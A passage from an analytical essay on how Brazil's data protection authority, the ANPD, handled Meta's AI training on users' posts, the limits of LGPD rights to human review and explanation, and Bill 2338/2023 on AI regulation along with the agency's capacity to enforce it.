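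Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, praised the decision on the day it was announced as legally well founded and an important precedent. It especially welcomed that the ANPD had treated the opt-out route as a dark pattern, a design that steers people away from a choice by hiding information. But it also called Meta's reuse of the data a substantial violation of data protection rules, a firmer conclusion than the one in the vote.

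### How training resumed

Meta asked the board to lift the suspension or, failing that, to give it more time to prove compliance. On 10 July, following a vote by another director, Joacil Rael, the board kept the suspension in place but gave Meta five more working days. Meta had described measures it intended to take, but had given no date for them and no evidence that any were in place. The board accepted that Meta could not, for technical reasons, confirm a complete halt within the original deadline.

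Meta then submitted a compliance plan, and on 30 August the board let training resume, except with the data of people under 18. The conditions in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum and from Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*.

| Concern in July | Condition in August | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Pseudonymisation before or during early training, and protection against re-identification | Whether legitimate interest can cover posts that reveal sensitive data |
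| Expectations and notice | Emails and app notifications at least 30 days ahead, with clearer privacy notices and banners | Whether notice is enough for posts made years earlier |
| Opting out | A direct link to the form, with fewer clicks, for users and non-users | How simple an opt-out has to be |
| Children and adolescents | No training on data from under-18s' accounts | How to exclude minors who appear in adults' posts |

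The plan dealt best with notice and opting out. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reported that the company began sending the notifications on 3 September. Because users had to get 30 days' notice, training on their data could not resume before early October. People without accounts could also use the form, but they would have to learn about the training some other way because emails and app notifications do not reach them.

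The other two conditions left larger gaps. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other direct identifiers, which reduces the risk that a model will reproduce facts about a named person. But it does not turn sensitive data into ordinary data or supply a legal basis under Article 11. If Wimmer's first objection was right in July, the August plan did not resolve it. The board said that it needed to examine further whether legitimate interest was a lawful basis for AI training, and left that question to the continuing investigation.

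The commitment that Digital Policy Alert describes concerns minors' accounts, but many pictures of Brazilian children are on their parents' accounts. Lima and Augustini had raised the practice of parents posting such pictures, known as "sharenting", when they discussed the July vote. The board's exception was for the data of under-18s, which appears to include those pictures, but the Future of Privacy Forum found no details in the decision about how Meta would comply. It is also unclear whether Meta had trained on any Brazilian data before the suspension, and what would happen to such data if it had.

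Lifting the suspension was still defensible. A preventive measure addresses an urgent risk, and the board judged that the plan had reduced that risk enough for the investigation to continue without the suspension. But the decision let Meta go on training under a legal basis that the ANPD had doubted in July and had not approved in August.

### What the ANPD has decided since

As of the start of December 2026, the ANPD does not appear to have published a final ruling on Meta's use of legitimate interest, more than two years after the company resumed training. In 2025 the case was at the inspection stage, which comes before any sanction proceeding, and ANPD staff were still deciding whether Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, could take part.

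A later case suggests that the ANPD's position is firmest on minors. The social network X had announced that from 15 November 2024 it would use people's posts to train its Grok model. The ANPD told Agência Brasil (2024) that it had been investigating the company's AI training since July. In December it gave X five days to stop training generative AI on under-18s' data, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024). X also had to turn off the data-sharing option for those users and change its privacy policy or help pages. The order did not ban training on adults' data.

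There is no public evidence that Wimmer wrote a vote in the X case. She returned to AI as rapporteur on the ANPD's regulatory sandbox, in which organisations test new systems under the authority's supervision. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*, Wimmer (2024) approved, with changes, the draft call for participants. That vote concerned the rules for taking part, not any company's training data.

More enforcement may follow. A staff note from ANPD (2025) on priorities for 2026 and 2027 proposes a target of 20 enforcement activities on emerging technologies, especially generative AI, by the end of 2027. Another five would examine secondary uses of data that are incompatible with the original purpose, which was close to the central issue in the Meta case. These targets give little indication of how many questions the agency will resolve, because opening a case and closing one both count as activities.

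Meta's training data is also being disputed in court, where a judge temporarily barred the company in November 2026 from collecting data from news sites to train AI (Pires, 2026, *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos para treinamento*). The injunction suspended a standard contract term that let account holders keep their accounts only if they authorised the collection. Unlike these publishers, the users in the ANPD's case could opt out and keep their accounts, so the injunction does not settle whether an opt-out is enough to make training on people's posts lawful.

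## What data protection law cannot do for AI governance

Wimmer and Doneda end their 2021 article by cautioning that the rights they analyse, to review and explanation, can put a heavy burden on the data subject and may come too late to prevent harm. In a footnote, they add that human intervention will not necessarily solve some problems, such as excessive data collection. These are mainly limits of individual rights. Data protection law as a whole can do somewhat more, because the LGPD also contains rules that the ANPD can enforce on everyone's behalf, as it did against Meta.

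### The burden on the individual

Suppose a job-seeker applies for forty jobs and is rejected for all of them, in many cases by software that screens CVs. To use Article 20, she must first find out which employers let software decide. She then has to ask each one for its criteria, deal with any claim of trade secrecy, request a review, and complain to the ANPD or a court if the employer ignores her. No single rejection is worth that much effort, even if similar software has shut her out of a whole profession.

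Wimmer and Doneda quote a stronger warning from the technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who wrote in 2018 that rights become dangerous when they are too hard to exercise or achieve too little, because "they give the illusion that something has been done". Edwards and Veale compared the right to explanation with consent to data sharing online, which began as a real protection for privacy but which most people now describe as meaningless. Meta's eight-step opt-out for Brazilians on Instagram shows how a company can offer a choice that few people will manage to use.

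Individual requests can also miss harm to a group. The job-seeker sees her own refusal but not how often the software rejects women or Black applicants, and the explanation of her score may look reasonable. Nor can a single data subject ask for a review of unfair transfers of wealth between social groups or changes in how people understand and organise society, which are among the problems that Wimmer and Doneda take from earlier scholars.

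The LGPD partly makes up for this by allowing collective court actions, so a consumer group could sue on behalf of thousands of applicants. It would still need evidence of how the software treats applicants collectively, and the employer holds that evidence.

### Reviews that come too late

Wimmer and Doneda are thinking here of harm to someone's liberty or physical safety. If police arrest a man because facial recognition software has matched him to a suspect, a review might free him the next morning, but he will still have spent a night in a cell. By then, an explanation could be more useful to him than a review, because it could support a claim for compensation.

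He would also struggle to invoke Article 20, because the LGPD excludes data processing solely for public security or criminal investigation and leaves it to a separate law. Doneda sat on a commission that the Chamber of Deputies set up to draft that law. Some of the most serious automated decisions about people therefore fall outside the LGPD, even under a broad reading of the right to review.

Involving a human earlier doesn't always help either. Wimmer and Doneda point out that the longer an autonomous weapon is switched on before it attacks, the greater the risk that the operator's reasons no longer hold. A police watchlist has the same weakness if an officer approves it in January and cameras still rely on it in June.

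### Excessive collection and inferred profiles

A reviewer looks at the result of a decision, but an organisation may have collected too much data before making it. In a case that arose after Wimmer and Doneda wrote, public schools in the southern Brazilian state of Paraná used facial recognition on pupils. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, ANPD investigators found five irregularities. They considered the legal basis inadequate, and said that the state had not shown that the systems were secure or beneficial and that its education department had obstructed the inspection. Staff who checked every match could correct misidentifications, but their checks would not establish whether the schools needed the children's biometric data in the first place.

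Profiling by inference raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a pharmacy chain works out from a customer's purchases that she is probably pregnant, and sends her advertisements for prams. A human can confirm that the inference is right, but the customer objects to the company making it at all.

In both cases, the LGPD has other tools, such as the principle of necessity and the stricter rules on sensitive data. The ANPD investigated Paraná under the LGPD. The footnote is therefore a good argument against relying on Article 20 alone, but a weaker one against data protection law in general.

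The more serious gap is that the LGPD does very little for people who suffer harm that has little to do with their data. Two of the article's examples, the self-driving car and the autonomous weapon, can cause such harm. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, it may never have been able to identify her, and her complaint would be about the car's safety.

### From the article to a bill

Wimmer and Doneda conclude that any discussion of human intervention has to include wider structures for governing and supervising automated decisions, adapted to the circumstances and the risks. The closest they come to designing these structures is citing a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero for a single assessment of a system's effects on human rights, ethics and society, with independent experts advising on the hardest cases. Such an assessment would help with both the burden and the delay,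 because the organisation would do the work and could do it before the system affected anyone.

Wimmer and Doneda wrote in 2021 that general laws on AI were still "embryonic", and mentioned one Brazilian proposal, Bill 21/2020, in a footnote. The following year the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft a more ambitious bill. Both were members, as was Juliano Maranhão, who later co-wrote the more permissive reading of Article 20. According to LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA*, the commission's draft was the origin of Bill 2338/2023, which Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, put forward. We cannot tell from Wimmer's membership which provisions she favoured.

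She was more explicit on 2 July 2024, when she met journalists to explain the order against Meta. Congresso em Foco reported her as saying that a specific law on AI could be an important step towards reducing concerns about the technology. She added that the ANPD could supervise compliance with it, because AI is closely related to data protection. At the same meeting she said that the ANPD had to act when it found violations of the LGPD. She wanted the agency to enforce the law it already had while Congress worked on another.

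Wimmer was a director proposing new powers for her own agency. Her argument is convincing for credit scoring and CV screening, where almost every complaint involves personal data, but much less so for self-driving cars, which a transport regulator would know more about.

### What Bill 2338/2023 would add

ANPD staff examined the bill soon after Pacheco introduced it, in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023). They found several points of interaction with the LGPD, compared the rights in the bill with those that data subjects already have, and discussed high-risk AI systems that process personal data. The overlap matters because a refused loan could fall under both laws, and two regulators might interpret the applicant's rights differently.

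The ANPD's answer was a "hybrid" system of regulation, which it proposed to the Senate in May 2024. It stressed the intrinsic connection between AI and data protection, and noted that its idea agreed with a text that the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, had presented in April (ANPD, 2024). The version the Senate passed that December broadly follows this model. The ANPD would coordinate a national system of AI regulation and directly cover areas that have no regulator of their own, while bodies such as the central bank would supervise AI in their sectors. In the loan example, the central bank might deal with the scoring model and the ANPD with the applicant's data.

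The Senate's text also goes beyond the LGPD and addresses some of the concerns raised in the 2021 article. It would ban certain uses of AI and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. People affected by a high-risk system would have rights to an explanation and to human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. This would restore, for high-risk systems only, a version of the human review that Bolsonaro vetoed in 2019. The bill also covers matters well outside data protection. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, notes that it would make AI developers pay copyright holders.

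None of this is law yet. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, shows that only four senators registered opposition. When the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, it shelved seven others, including Bill 21/2020, which Wimmer and Doneda mention in a footnote.

The Chamber has been much slower. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted agreement with the Senate first, presumably because the bill would return there if the Chamber changed it. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections.

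By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, with no sign of a vote since. Ribeiro's report could change any of the provisions described here, including the ANPD's role.

### How far the ANPD may go without an AI law

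Until Congress acts, the ANPD has to work with the LGPD. Companies that use AI have an obvious interest in arguing that the agency can ask for nothing beyond what the law already requires. Some respondents to the agency's consultation on AI made this argument about human review.

An agency cannot create duties without support in a statute. If the ANPD required a human to conduct every review under Article 20, it would come close to reinstating the paragraph that Bolsonaro vetoed. But the LGPD does give the ANPD the job of deciding what "necessity" or "legitimate expectations" mean when a company trains a model. The ANPD's order against Meta applied existing articles to a new practice, which seems well within the agency's powers, even if a court might disagree with the result.

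The ANPD has faced the broader accusation of having "superpowers", mostly over its work on social networks. Waldemar Ortunho, its president until November, rejected this in an interview with Motta (2026), *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*. He said the accusations of censorship came from people who opposed the agency's enforcement work.

Technology companies also see risks in a weak ANPD. A week after that interview, *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported that the sector feared the agency would lose ground after a new initiative by the Ministry of Justice, and that different parts of the government would compete to write the rules for digital platforms. The companies would probably prefer one regulator with limited powers to several with overlapping ones, and Wimmer's proposal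 would fit their wish to avoid overlapping regulators fairly well.

The agency's new legal status may help it resist pressure from both sides. Baumert (2026), in *Elevation of Brazil ANPD to federal regulator brings tougher enforcement tests*, discussed the change with Wimmer in May. In Baumert's account, the ANPD has gained more independence in its decisions, but also faces closer federal oversight and immediately has more work, especially on children's data.

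### Eight finished cases out of 36

The ANPD may not be able to handle a larger role, since it had finished only eight of its 36 sanction proceedings by October 2026. According to Queiroz, 21 of the 36 came from one exercise, in which the agency checked whether 56 organisations had appointed a data protection officer and given people a way to contact them. It opened proceedings against 21 that had not answered its requests. Only 15 proceedings in six years concerned anything else, which is few for an agency that might have to supervise AI across the economy.

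The completion rate looks less bad given the age of the cases. Palhares (2026), in *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, counted 24 sanction proceedings started by the end of July, apparently in 2026 alone. If so, at most 12 of the 36 began before 2026, and many of the 28 unfinished cases had been open for less than a year. Palhares, a lawyer in private practice, describes the agency's new manner as "demanding".

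In its defence, the ANPD says it prefers correction to punishment. It starts with guidance and warnings, and penalises an organisation only if these fail. Of the 56 organisations in the exercise, 27 complied in full without any sanction. The ANPD can also combine correction with punishment. When it fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 153.7 million reais (about $28 million) in August over children's data, ANPD (2026) announced that the company had also agreed to a compliance plan.

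This defence works better for simple duties than for AI. Anyone can see whether a company has published a contact address, so a warning may be enough. With AI, companies often do not know what the law requires, and a negotiated correction may not clarify this. Meta improved its notices and resumed training while its legal basis remained unresolved. Queiroz also objects that nobody can tell how well the approach works unless the ANPD has figures showing how many organisations changed their practices.

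The agency is trying to build its expertise. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reported in September that the agency was setting up an internal AI centre, with its own infrastructure and specialist training, so that staff could analyse AI systems themselves. Lucas Anjos, who co-wrote the 2023 analysis and now heads the innovation department, said AI was already a leading concern for the agency's enforcement and rulemaking staff, whatever happened to the bills in Congress. His department had grown from 17 people in April to 43.

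The department also runs the regulatory sandbox that Wimmer worked on in 2024. Three companies, in medical diagnosis, transport and security for the financial sector, have been testing ways to make automated decisions more transparent and explainable under Article 20. This could give the ANPD direct evidence, which it has mostly lacked, of what companies can explain about their systems and at what cost. But three companies are a small sample, and those with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

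The agency still depends on outsiders for other research. According to Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, it has hired five consultants through the United Nations Development Programme, at about 82,800 reais (roughly $15,000) each, to study five topics, including AI agents. Queiroz criticises it for paying others to study matters at the core of its own work. Regulators normally commission outside studies, and AI agents are new enough to justify some help. Keeping the expertise may be harder, since most of the ANPD's staff are on loan or on temporary contracts.
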